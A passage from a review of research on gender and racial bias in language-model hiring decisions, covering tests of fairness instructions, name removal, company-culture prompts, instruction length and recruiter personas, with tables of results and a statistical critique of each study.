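The second of the newer tests is better for measuring the size of a change. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether the preference for women that others had found in Western settings would also appear in Japan, where women hold only about 11% of management positions. They took 60 anonymized American résumés from the *JobFair* collection and had Claude convert them into the standard Japanese format. They submitted each résumé for two jobs under twelve men's and twelve women's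 names, all with the surname Sato. With five models and three conditions, this came to 43,200 requests. The models scored each candidate from 1 to 10.

In the baseline condition, the prompt showed the name and did not mention fairness. In another, an instruction in Japanese told the model to completely ignore the candidate's name and gender, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only the skills, experience and achievements in the work history. In the last condition, software replaced the name with a placeholder before the model saw the résumé.

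Women scored 0.162 points higher than men in the baseline condition. They scored higher for all four jobs (finance manager, secretary, doctor and nurse), and even on how well they would fit into a Japanese workplace.

To compare models, Hoffstedde and colleagues use an effect size known as *d*<sub>z</sub>. They subtract the man's score from the woman's for each pair of otherwise identical résumés, then divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how much they vary from pair to pair:

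*d*<sub>z</sub> = average difference / standard deviation of the differences

Suppose two models both score women 0.2 points higher on average. If the standard deviation is 0.4 for one model and 2 for the other, their effect sizes (*d*<sub>z</sub>) are 0.5 and 0.1. A high *d*<sub>z</sub> can mean that a small preference is very consistent. Across all five models, *d*<sub>z</sub> was 0.219, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.74 points.

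The table shows each model's effect size, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them. Positive numbers mean that women scored higher.

| Model | Baseline | With the instruction | Name removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.383 (0.303 to 0.463) | 0.287 (0.206 to 0.367) | No estimate, because of refusals |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.343 | Women still significantly ahead | Near zero |
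| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.310 (0.230 to 0.391) | 0.242 (0.162 to 0.322) | Near zero |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.153 (0.072 to 0.233) | 0.081 (0.001 to 0.161) | Near zero |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 (−0.010 to 0.153) | 0.125 (0.043 to 0.207) | Near zero |

Hoffstedde and colleagues conclude that the instruction did not meaningfully reduce bias. Their main evidence is the interaction term in their statistical model, which estimates that the instruction reduced women's advantage by 0.023 points, or about 14% of the original gap. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.068 points to a rise of 0.021, so the result is compatible with no change.

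The interval is also compatible with a moderate improvement. A fall of 0.068 would remove about 42% of the gap, which many employers would consider worth adding a few sentences to the prompt. The interval does rule out a complete fix, because even that favourable figure would leave women about 0.09 points ahead, but "no meaningful reduction" is a stronger claim than the numbers support.

The results for individual models are no more decisive. The effect size fell by a quarter for GPT-4o and by nearly half for DeepSeek-V3, and it rose for Llama. The fall for GPT-4o is about 1.7 times its standard error and the rise for Llama about 0.9 times, both below the usual threshold of 1.96. These figures are rough because they treat the two conditions as independent, although the same résumés appear in both. Llama's gap became statistically significant only after the instruction, but the change could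 easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the instruction created a bias.

### Removing the name

Removing the name almost eliminated women's advantage in the four models the researchers could analyse. This was inevitable, because without the name each model received the same text twice. The result confirms that the name caused the gap, but removing names would not necessarily make real hiring fair, because proxies for gender would remain.

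The identical pairs provide a useful measure of noise. Hoffstedde and colleagues set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, yet 17% of these pairs still received different scores. The standard deviation of these differences was 0.57 points, compared with about 0.74 when the names were visible. Much of the variation between "Haruto Sato" and "Honoka Sato" therefore had nothing to do with gender. This noise increases the standard deviation, which makes *d*<sub>z</sub> smaller than it would be for a perfectly consistent model.

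Removing names also created a practical problem. GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which "[PRIVATE_PERSON]" replaced the name, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. The researchers left GPT-4o out of this part of the analysis because the refused résumés might differ from the rest. A neutral label such as "Candidate A", which Rozado used with 22 models, might avoid the problem, but an employer would need to check for refusals before relying on it.

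### Why the later results were weaker

The age of the models doesn't explain the difference well. Gerszberg and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are from the same period as Claude 2.0, and their diversity line didn't help. Each model's training may matter more, since Ganguli and colleagues found that the same instruction produced opposite gaps at different stages of training.

Differences in wording probably explain part of the contrast. The "Illegal to discriminate" prompt that worked on Claude 2.0 prohibited both favouring and penalizing disadvantaged groups, which suited a model that already favoured women and minorities. The diversity line contained no such warning. But wording can't easily explain the Japanese result, because Hoffstedde and colleagues explicitly told the models not to use the name or infer gender from it. They tried only one version of the instruction, though,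 and acknowledge that another might work better.

Hoffstedde and colleagues argue that the models kept inferring gender from the name despite the instruction. In the law-school experiment, by contrast, the prompt included the student's race as an explicit label. Perhaps such instructions work better on explicit labels than on associations with a name. Neither experiment tested this directly, which would require comparing the same instruction with labels and with names.

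The timing of the reasoning may also have mattered. Ganguli and colleagues got their largest reduction in stereotyping when the model reasoned about bias before it answered. In the Japanese experiment, the models gave their scores and explained them afterwards, so the explanation could not influence the score. But reasoning before answering also contributed to the overcorrection in the law-school test, so it is not a dependable remedy.

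Another possibility is that the early tests were recognizable as tests. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) suggests that models may have learned from online material how gender bias usually appears in evaluations, and may behave differently when a prompt resembles an evaluation or mentions gender explicitly. The question about the grandfather and the cab comes from a public benchmark, and its purpose is fairly easy to guess. A fairness instruction might make that purpose more obvious. According to Hoffstedde and colleagues, small changes to a prompt often shifted the bias or reversed its direction in that paper's experiments.

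Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers describe their results. Ganguli and colleagues reported a 43% fall in stereotyping from the instruction alone as a success, while Hoffstedde and colleagues reported a failure even though they could not rule out a 42% fall in their gap. The two percentages measure different things, and the first is an estimate while the second is the edge of an interval, but both experiments are consistent with a partial reduction.

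The early prompts were also much simpler than a real job application. The law-school prompt contained two numbers about the student, and Claude 2.0 judged people from a single paragraph. Karvonen and Marks found that fairness instructions often fail when the prompt describes a real company and its requirements.

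## Do fairness instructions hold up with a realistic employer, and does length help?

Karvonen and Marks gave seven models a fairness instruction and asked them to screen résumés. With a simple prompt, the models accepted Black and White candidates at almost the same rate. When the prompt also named a real company and described its culture, all seven favoured Black candidates, one of them by an average of 12 percentage points. Longer instructions did not reliably reduce the gaps. Of the four instructions tested, the longest had the largest average gap by race but the smallest by gender.

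### The bare prompt and the realistic one

The prompt began by assigning the model the role of "a candidate screening agent" that had to decide whether to interview someone. This role did not describe the model as fair. A fairness instruction came next, followed by the job description, the résumé, and a reminder to answer only yes or no.

The researchers took 120 real information technology résumés from the collection that Veldanda and colleagues had used, and in most runs left out nine very long ones. They gave each résumé names and pronouns that signalled a race and a gender, such as Tamika Williams (she/her) and Todd Baker (he/him). Each model made 216 to 240 decisions about each group.

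The realistic version for Meta said the company was hiring mid-level IT staff in San Francisco, Palo Alto and Seattle. It then reproduced several hundred words from Meta's careers page, including values such as "Move fast", and asked the model to keep them in mind. Other versions described General Motors and a Palantir job in Texas.

Some prompts also limited how many candidates the model should accept. They described a job that usually drew more than 200 applications and a company that could interview only ten people. They then instructed the model to accept roughly the top 10%, although ten out of 200 is 5%. The models judged each résumé without seeing the others, so they couldn't apply the limit exactly. Gemma-3 27B still accepted more than 70% of candidates.

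The table compares the bare prompt with the Meta version. Each figure is an average over the four instructions, calculated from the published tables and rounded to a whole point. Positive numbers mean Black candidates or women did better.

| Model | Race gap, bare prompt | Race gap, Meta | Gender gap, bare prompt | Gender gap, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −1 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
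| Gemma-3 27B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2 | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

In the Meta setting, Black candidates did better in all 28 combinations of model and instruction, and women did better in 25. Of the other three, one was a tie and two favored men by less than half a point. The results for General Motors and Palantir went in the same direction.

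The averages make the bare prompt look slightly better than it was. Even with no company description in the prompt, one of the four instructions left women 6.8 points ahead with GPT-4o, and another left Black candidates 5.1 points ahead with Mistral.

Naming a firm may not be enough to produce gaps this large. Gao and colleagues also named a firm, and the largest racial gap among the newer models was about 3 points. Their prompts had no culture text, but they also had no fairness instruction. The models and candidates were different too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

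### Reasons, limits and stricter screening

Karvonen and Marks also asked some models to write one or two sentences of reasoning before answering. With the Meta description, this chain of thought reduced the racial gap, but the gap grew again when the prompt included the top-10% limit. The table shows each model's average gap in favour of Black candidates, with the share of all candidates it accepted in brackets. Both figures are calculated from the published tables.

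| Model | Yes or no only | Reasons first | Reasons first, with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 (59%) | 4 (80%) | 5 (20%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 (49%) | 0 (87%) | 7 (47%) |
| Claude | 9 (68%) | 2 (84%) | 8 (62%) |

Karvonen and Marks write that reasoning eliminated the bias until they added the limit. That is true of Gemini, but GPT-4o favoured Black candidates by about 4 points even without the limit. Adding the limit hardly changed GPT-4o's racial gap but raised its gap in favour of women from about 4 points to about 8. The Claude row also mixes two models. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone under the limit, so the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the two conditions with reasoning.

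The acceptance rates in brackets may partly explain this. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are close enough to the cutoff for a name to change the outcome. Gemini had almost no gap when it accepted 87% of candidates and a gap of 7 or 8 points when it accepted about half. The Meta description cut Mistral's acceptance rate from 87% to 40% and Gemma-3 12B's from 86% to 54%, and these two developed the largest racial gaps of the four open models.

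Leniency may therefore explain some of the apparent fairness with the bare prompt, but it can't explain all of it. With the bare prompt, GPT-4o accepted about 75% of candidates and had a racial gap of only 1 point. With the Meta description and reasons, it accepted 80% and had a gap of 4 points. A better test would make the bare prompt stricter until the model accepted the same share of candidates as it does with the company description, and then compare the gaps.

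A gap of a given size is also more serious when screening is strict. In one run with the limit, GPT-4o accepted 28 of 222 Black candidates and 14 of 222 White ones. The gap was only 6.3 points, about the same as GPT-4o's average under the yes-or-no format, but Black candidates were twice as likely to get an interview. That is a ratio of 0.50, far below the four-fifths threshold. An employer with hundreds of applicants for a few places is likely to screen this strictly.

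### Did the diversity language cause the gap?

Part of Meta's culture text praised people "from all backgrounds" and the value of many different voices. A model might read this as a request to favour candidates from underrepresented groups. To test this, Karvonen and Marks deleted the end of the text, which contained the passages on diversity and accessibility, and retested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The preference for Black candidates and women remained about as large.

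This is good evidence that the deleted passages were not the main cause. The company description as a whole could still be the cause, because the shortened text kept phrases such as "Serve everyone" and a line about levelling the playing field for businesses. It also still named Meta, and the models may have learned associations with Meta's hiring from their training text.

The other two companies don't settle the question, because the General Motors text includes the instruction "Be Inclusive" and the Palantir text mentions a wide range of backgrounds. A better test would use an invented company with a culture text about, for example, punctuality and careful bookkeeping. If the gap still appeared, neither diversity language nor a famous name could explain it.

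The realistic prompts also typically lacked a detailed job description, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, though most real prompts include one. A list of required skills might give a model more to base its decision on and reduce the influence of names. It might also make the model stricter and widen the gap.

### Four instructions of different lengths

The four fairness instructions differed in content as well as length. The list below runs from shortest to longest and uses descriptive labels as their names.

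| Instruction | Words | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reminder | 24 | Discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal, and the company does not want political bias either |
| Assumption check | 40 | Look for hidden assumptions; if an applicant lacks a requirement, ask whether the job really needs it or whether it mainly excludes protected groups |
| Two-way ban | 68 | Demographics must not influence the decision, whether for or against disadvantaged groups, because either would cause legal trouble |
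| Statement of principles | About 250 | Judge skills and evidence, don't replace one bias with another, audit the results, and make decisions that the company could defend |

Karvonen and Marks adapted the two-way ban from the prompts that Tamkin and colleagues had tested on Claude 2.0. Their main results average over the four instructions, but an appendix gives separate figures for each. The next table shows average gaps in percentage points, calculated from those figures. The Meta columns cover all seven models in the yes-or-no format, and the General Motors columns cover the four open models with the top-10% limit. Black candidates and women were ahead in every cell.

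| Instruction | Race, Meta | Gender, Meta | Race, General Motors | Gender, General Motors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reminder | 7.7 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Assumption check | 7.0 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Two-way ban | 6.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Statement of principles | 8.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 2.9 |

In the Meta setting, the gender gap shrank steadily as the instructions got longer. The racial gap also shrank until the statement of principles, which had the largest racial gap of all. This is odd because that text specifically warns against favouring candidates by race in either direction.

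The General Motors results don't support the idea that longer instructions generally help. The shortest instruction had the smallest gaps by both race and gender. The statement of principles again had the largest racial gap. It had the smallest gender gap for five of the seven models in the Meta setting, but for none of the four in the General Motors setting.

### One model in detail

Within a single model, results differ greatly between instructions, which the averages don't show. The clearest example is Mistral Small 24B, an open model from the French company Mistral. The table gives its acceptance rates in the Meta setting, and the ratio is the White rate divided by the Black rate.

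| Instruction | White | Black | Race gap | Ratio | Men | Women | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reminder | 29.7% | 44.1% | 14.4 | 0.67 | 32.9% | 41.0% | 8.1 |
| Assumption check | 36.0% | 50.9% | 14.9 | 0.71 | 37.8% | 49.1% | 11.3 |
| Two-way ban | 30.2% | 34.2% | 4.1 | 0.88 | 30.2% | 34.2% | 4.1 |
| Statement of principles | 39.8% | 52.8% | 13.0 | 0.75 | 44.4% | 48.1% | 3.7 |

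With the two-way ban, Mistral's racial gap was less than a third as large as with any other instruction, and only this version passed the four-fifths rule. The gap was smaller than under the legal reminder because Mistral accepted fewer Black candidates. Their acceptance rate was 10 points lower under the ban, while the rate for White candidates was about the same (30.2% against 29.7%).

Testing only one model with one job description could mislead an employer. The two-way ban looked best on Mistral with the Meta description, but it left Gemini with a gap of 10.8 points, close to the 11.3 points with the statement of principles and twice the 5.4 points with the assumption check. With the General Motors description and the limit, the ban had little advantage even on Mistral, where the racial gap was 4.5 points, compared with 5.0 with the legal reminder.

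In the Meta setting, each of the four instructions produced the smallest racial gap for at least one model. The statement of principles had the largest average gap, but it produced the largest gap for only one model, Gemini. The legal reminder produced the largest gap for four models, and its average was lower mainly because GPT-4o's gap with it was only 1.3 points. Without GPT-4o, the legal reminder would have the largest average gap (8.8 points, against 8.5 for the statement of principles).

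### Why these figures can't isolate length

The four texts differ in too many ways for their word counts to explain the results. The assumption check tells the model to question requirements that might exclude protected groups. This could make it more lenient with candidates it associates with those groups, and the text doesn't warn against favouring them. The statement of principles includes that warning, but it also discusses systemic inequality and praises teams that are "both diverse and excellent". It calls for regular audits of the system's outputs, which a model that sees one résumé at a time can't carry out. Any of these passages could change the gap.

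The samples are also small. With 222 pairs of decisions, one flip changes the gap by nearly half a point. Mistral's 14.4-point gap with the legal reminder amounts to 32 more acceptances for Black candidates than for White candidates. The 95% margin of error on that gap is at least about 4.6 points either way, and wider if any decisions flipped in the other direction.

Averaging over seven models reduces the noise, but not enough to rank the instructions. If a typical gap for one model has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two seven-model averages has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The largest difference between instructions in the average race gap is 2.1 points, which is around the usual threshold for significance before correcting for the six possible comparisons. This calculation is rough because the same résumés appear in every condition and the published tables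 don't give the number of flips.

The most serious limitation is that the tables have no condition without a fairness instruction. They show that large gaps can exist despite an instruction, which is enough to warn an employer against relying on one, but they don't show whether the instructions helped. Without any instruction, Mistral's racial gap in the Meta setting might have been 20 points, in which case all four texts reduced it, or 3 points, in which case they all increased it. Karvonen and Marks conclude that prompting is unreliable, and the variation between models and settings supports that conclusion. The stronger claim that the instructions had no effect would need the missing baseline.

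### What happens when a rule is more emphatic

A smaller experiment did include a baseline. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested two small open models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Their hiring prompts covered 40 jobs and gave only the applicant's name, years of experience, degree and number of referrals. The names suggested that the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White. The fairness instruction was a single sentence at the end of the prompt.

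To measure bias, the researchers compared the decisions on each profile, or set of qualifications, under names from all four groups. They counted a yes as 1 and a no as 0, took the standard deviation of the four decisions, averaged this over all the profiles and multiplied by 100. A profile scores 0 if all four applicants get the same answer and 50 if two are hired and two rejected. The table shows the average scores for hiring and the percentage-point change in the share of applicants hired.

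| Sentence added | Gemma, bias score | Gemma, change in share hired | Llama, bias score | Llama, change in share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | – | 26.8 | – |
| Do not discriminate | 20.3 | −20 | 1.8 | +30 |
| Do not discriminate, as it is illegal and unethical | 20.6 | −36 | 1.3 | +30 |
| We do not support affirmative action | 0 | −64 | 0.7 | +30 |
| It is "very" important that demographics have no influence | 0 | −64 | 0.6 | +30 |
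| The same, with "very" twice | 0 | −64 | 0.7 | +30 |
| The same, with "very" four times | 0 | −64 | 1.0 | +30 |

Several of these sentences removed the hiring gap only by making the models useless for choosing between candidates. Gemma went from hiring 64% of applicants without a fairness sentence to hiring none, while Llama hired almost everyone. An employer who looked only at the gap would count both results as successes.

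Repeating "very" tests length and emphasis almost in isolation, because the rest of the sentence stays the same. In hiring, the repetition made no difference to Gemma, which already rejected everyone after a single "very". In a similar task about university admissions, Gemma admitted 55% of applicants with no added sentence, 3.8% with one "very", 2.9% with two and 0.2% with four. The extra emphasis made Gemma stricter, but there was no sign that it made the model fairer in any useful sense.

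Adding the words "as it is illegal and unethical" had no consistent effect either. In hiring, Gemma's bias score barely changed, while the share of applicants it hired fell by another 16 points. In admissions, its bias score rose from 19.6 to 23.1 and it became more lenient. Both models are much smaller than those Karvonen and Marks tested, and the profiles are far simpler than a résumé, so the models employers use may not react as extremely.

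### Longer roles and personas

Researchers have studied length more directly with personas, the characters or kinds of expert a prompt tells a model to act as. None of the following experiments measured fairness in hiring, so they can only suggest how length might affect an outcome gap.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, wrote expert roles at three lengths. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. But length helped with safety. On one test, the shortest version of a "Safety Monitor" role raised the share of harmful requests that the model refused by 8.9 points, and the longest raised it by 17.7.

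Hu and colleagues explain this by the stage of training at which a model learns each ability. Models learn to refuse harmful requests during alignment training, and a detailed role seems to strengthen what they learned there. They learn most facts earlier, and the extra instructions seem to interfere with recalling them. If this explanation also applies to fairness, a long statement of principles might strengthen whatever the model learned about fairness in training, including any preference for disadvantaged groups. That would fit the large racial gaps Karvonen and Marks found with the longest instruction, but not the small gender gap they found with it in the Meta setting. Hu and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

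Other experiments found that the content of a persona mattered more than its length. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) described the same people in texts of 12 to 2,050 tokens (words or parts of words) and used these personas to predict how people would respond to companies' social media posts. Accuracy varied between 54% and 64% with no steady trend, and the 15-token and 1,570-token versions tied for the best result. Adding attributes had a clearer effect. As the personas went from age and gender alone to five attributes, the distance between one model's internal representations of different people fell by more than half.

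A short persona can also have most of the effect of a long one. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, compared five levels of detail, from no persona to a life story of about 150 words, and measured how varied seven models' opinions were across 100 questions. On most models, one sentence naming an occupation produced most of the gain in variety. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not consistently help, and made some models' opinions less varied. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) likewise found no significant difference between generic and specific personas in how accurately a model predicted where people would first click on a screen.

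The closest evidence on bias comes from *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), which varied how much detail a prompt gave and measured cognitive biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Models best resisted anchoring, and the tendency to agree with a view already stated, when the prompt had a fairly low level of detail, with basic context and one clear directive. A short, explicit fairness rule might therefore work better than a page of principles, but a model's preference for certain names may work quite differently from anchoring.

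*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues the opposite, that more detailed and realistic profiles produce better simulations of personality. One of its experiments compared full profiles with extremely short ones, such as "You are a 23-year-old woman." The short ones leave out most of the facts about the person, so an advantage for the full profiles wouldn't show that length itself helps. Simulating a person is also a different task from judging one. More facts about a character could plausibly make a simulation more lifelike, but a recruiter's life story has no obvious bearing on which candidate is better.

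The length of the rest of the prompt may matter too. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) combined eight personas with prompts of 100 to 900 tokens and found that above 800 tokens the personas no longer significantly shifted the model's answers. A short fairness instruction could likewise lose its influence when several hundred words about a company follow it. But many résumés in Karvonen and Marks's bare prompt were already long, and the models showed almost no racial gap with that prompt, so length alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two settings.

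### An experiment that would isolate length

To find out whether length matters, researchers would need to change the number of words while keeping the rule the same. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied a different subject, tested whether a reminder not to see false correlations affected a model's internal activity through its content or just its length. It compared the reminder with a placeholder of about the same length that asked only for a clear, properly formatted answer. Only the reminder substantially increased the activity associated with analytical and causal reasoning.

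A similar experiment on hiring could use six versions of the prompt.

| Version | Text added to the role, job description and résumé |
|---|---|
| No instruction | Nothing |
| Short rule | A 25-word ban on using race or gender, for or against anyone |
| Rule with filler | The same rule, plus 225 words about how to format the answer |
| Repeated rule | The same rule restated in different words, up to 250 words |
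| Principles | 250 words that add reasons, examples and a method for judging candidates |
| Filler only | 250 words about formatting, with no rule |

Comparing the short rule with no instruction would show whether the rule works. Adding filler to the rule would show whether extra words weaken it, and repeating the rule would show whether more emphasis strengthens it. The repeated rule and the principles are the same length, so a difference in their results would come from the content. Using filler alone would show whether a longer prompt changes the gap without mentioning fairness.

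The instruction should stay in the same place in every version, because Hu and colleagues found that moving a role between the system prompt and the user's message changed its effect on some models. The experiment would also need to report acceptance rates and run each version twice, once with a bare prompt and once with a realistic company description.

It would need far more decisions than Karvonen and Marks collected. If *f* is the share of pairs in which the name changes the decision and *n* is the number of pairs, the standard error of the difference between two versions' gaps is roughly

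√(2*f* / *n*)

when the gaps are small and the two sets of decisions are independent. An 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference requires a standard error of about 0.7 points. If names change the decision in 10% of pairs, each version needs about 3,900 pairs for every model, nearly 18 times as many as the 222 in a typical run.

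## Does the role given to the model matter, apart from the rules?

The role can matter a great deal. In one experiment that gave a model no rule against bias, changing only the character it played moved the share of women it chose from 11% to 99%, neither of which is impartial. The few experiments that used an explicitly impartial role either added a fairness rule or tested something other than hiring.

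### Mr. X or Ms. X

*Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) is the largest test of the model's assigned identity. It used 332,044 job advertisements from the Indian government's National Career Services website. The researchers showed a model each advertisement and told it that two applicants, Mr. X and Ms. X, had the same skills and background. The model had to choose one to interview. The basic prompt contained no résumé, role or fairness instruction.

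They ran this prompt on six mid-sized open models, then repeated it with Ms. X listed first. The table shows how often each model chose the woman when it made a choice. The last column is the average of the other two.

| Model | Mr. X first | Ms. X first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41% |
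| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93% |

The paper's abstract reports that most of the models tended to favour men, but only three of the six did when Mr. X came first. When the two orders are averaged, only Qwen and Llama 3.1 favour men. Ministral appeared biased against women almost entirely because it nearly always picked whoever came first.

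The models' choices also matched occupational stereotypes. Llama 3.1 chose the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded the very few advertisements that specified a man or a woman.

### Ten personalities

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi then gave Llama 3.1 different personalities. They chose this model because its answers were fairly balanced and hardly changed with the order of the applicants. The personalities were based on the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. For each trait, the researchers used one description of a person high in it and one of a person low in it. The prompt still contained no rule against bias.

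To measure stereotyping, they calculated how differently the model spread men and women across occupations. If *f* is an occupation's share of all the jobs for which the model chose the woman, and *m* is its share of the jobs for which it chose the man, the dissimilarity index is

*D* = ½ × the sum of |*f* − *m*| over all occupations

Suppose a model picks the woman for 60 teaching jobs and 40 building jobs, and the man for 40 teaching jobs and 60 building jobs. The shares differ by 0.2 in each occupation, so *D* is 20%. An index of 0% means both sexes get the same mix of jobs, and 100% means they never share an occupation.

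The index is hard to interpret when a model picks one sex almost every time. The researchers therefore also took the probability the model gave to "Ms." for each advertisement and moved the cut-off until women got half of the recommendations. The last two columns of the table use this adjustment. The pay gap is the difference, in log points, between the advertised wages of the jobs recommended to women and those recommended to men. A gap of 9 log points means the women's jobs paid about 9% less, and a gap of 36 means they paid about 30% less.

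| Personality | Women chosen | Refused to choose | Dissimilarity index | Pay gap against women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 5.9% | 25% | 9 |
| High openness | 95.4% | Low | 32% | 68 |
| Low openness | 26.4% | Low | 30% | 89 |
| High conscientiousness | 23.1% | 0.7% | 35% | 61 |
| Low conscientiousness | 47.8% | 26.6% | 4.5% | −2 |
| High extraversion | 43.8% | 0.8% | 28% | 33 |
| Low extraversion | 61.5% | Low | 25–26% | 57 |
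| High agreeableness | 78.6% | Low | 25–26% | 54 |
| Low agreeableness | 11.0% | 64.0% | 14.3% | 36 |
| High emotional stability | 42.9% | Low | 25–26% | 55 |
| Low emotional stability | 44.6% | 25.2% | 5.7% | 6 |

These are very large effects for a paragraph that doesn't mention gender, but some of the descriptions contain other hints. The high-openness text describes the person's views as liberal, and the low-openness text describes them as conservative. The model's associations with politics might explain much of the difference between 95% and 26%.

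In this experiment, the model given the personality of a conscientious recruiter almost never refused to choose, picked women less than a quarter of the time and produced the most segregated recommendations of all. Employers might well describe their own model as organized and careful, because those traits sound desirable in a recruiter.

### Why the less agreeable personality stereotyped less

The low-agreeableness description portrays a selfish, arrogant person who will take advantage of others. It reduced the dissimilarity index from about 25% to 14%. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi link this to an "agreeableness bias" in language models. Alignment training may teach a model to match people's apparent expectations, including their stereotypes, and a disagreeable personality would weaken that tendency.

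Some of their evidence supports this. When they had the model play historical figures, the figures it rated as more agreeable produced more segregated recommendations. Each extra point of agreeableness on a seven-point scale went with a 2.2-percentage-point increase in the segregation index, after the researchers accounted for the other traits and the share of women chosen.

Other results fit the theory less well. About 2% of the advertisements openly asked for a man or a woman, and an agreeable model should have complied more often. Llama 3.1's agreement with these requests, on a scale where 0% is chance level, was 77% without a personality. It fell to 26% with high agreeableness and 23% with low agreeableness, so the two opposite personalities had almost the same effect. The agreeable personality also barely changed the dissimilarity index.

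Another explanation is that words such as "immorality" in the description of the disagreeable personality triggered the model's safety training. With that personality, the model declined to choose for 64% of the advertisements, often saying that it could not favour an applicant because of gender. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi think these refusals may reflect a principled stance against bias, but a selfish and immoral character has no obvious reason to object to discrimination. Safety training seems more likely, and it is how the researchers explain the model's refusals when it had to play Stalin or Mao.

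The refusals also make the lower index harder to interpret, because it covers only the 36% of advertisements for which the model made a choice. If the model refused most often when the stereotype was strongest, the remaining jobs would look less segregated even if the personality had changed nothing else.

Low conscientiousness and low emotional stability reduced the index further, to about 5%. The model often refused with remarks that expressed indifference or anxiety, such as "Can't be bothered." A recruiter who hardly reads the advertisement avoids matching women to nursing and men to construction only by failing to match anyone to a suitable job. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi similarly warn about the quality of these recommendations.

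An employer would gain little from the disagreeable personality. With it, the model picked the man 89% of the time when it did choose, and the pay gap grew from 9 to 36 log points. The lower index also depends on the adjusted cut-off. In the model's unadjusted answers, the index was 8.3% without a personality and 7.3% with the disagreeable one.

### Ninety-nine historical figures

In another version of the prompt, the researchers told the model to imagine that it was one of 99 people from a 1999 television documentary about the most influential people of the millennium. Almost all of these roles increased the share of women chosen. The exceptions were Ronald Reagan, Elizabeth I, Machiavelli and the film director D. W. Griffith, which lowered it slightly.

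The model chose the woman most often when it was given the role of a campaigner for women's rights. It chose her 99.1% of the time as Mary Wollstonecraft and 95.1% as the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger. The two applicants had identical skills, so an impartial recruiter would choose each of them about half the time, or decline to choose. The model favoured men by 18 points without a role and women by 98 points as Wollstonecraft, which is a large overcorrection. It was probably imitating what it associates with an advocate for women rather than with a neutral judge.

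A rate of 50% wouldn't prove impartiality either, since Ministral reached 51% across the two orders by picking whoever came first.

The model refused to choose for 99% of the advertisements when playing Adolf Hitler, 57% as Joseph Stalin and 48% as Sanger, but for fewer than 1% as Shakespeare or Elvis Presley. After the adjustment, the dissimilarity index was lowest for Stalin, at 3.8%, and among the highest for Albert Einstein and Marie Curie, at 32–33%. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi conclude that playing an admired character can weaken a model's safeguards, while playing a notorious one can strengthen them.

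The experiment shows that an identity alone can change a model's choices, but it probably exaggerates how much this matters in ordinary screening. The model had to pick a man or a woman without résumés to compare, so it had little besides gender and its persona on which to base the choice. Rozado's results suggest that a forced choice magnifies small preferences. The persona tests also used only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and none of the personas was a fair or impartial recruiter.

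### Recruiter or job seeker

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) compared two more ordinary roles: the person who judges a candidate and the person who wants the job. The researchers, who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, tested six small open models without a fairness instruction.

In the recruiter role, the model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend a job to a candidate. The prompt gave the candidate's gender but nothing about their background. In the job-seeker role, the model played a man or a woman and rated that person's interest in the job. Half of the 40 advertisements used assertive words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and the other half used cooperative words such as "supportive". The job titles also differed to match the wording.

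| Role | Gender | Assertive wording | Cooperative wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Women | 6.72 | 7.53 | +0.82 |
| Recruiter | Men | 6.85 | 7.11 | +0.26 |
| Job seeker | Women | 8.35 | 8.47 | +0.12 |
| Job seeker | Men | 8.46 | 8.22 | −0.23 |

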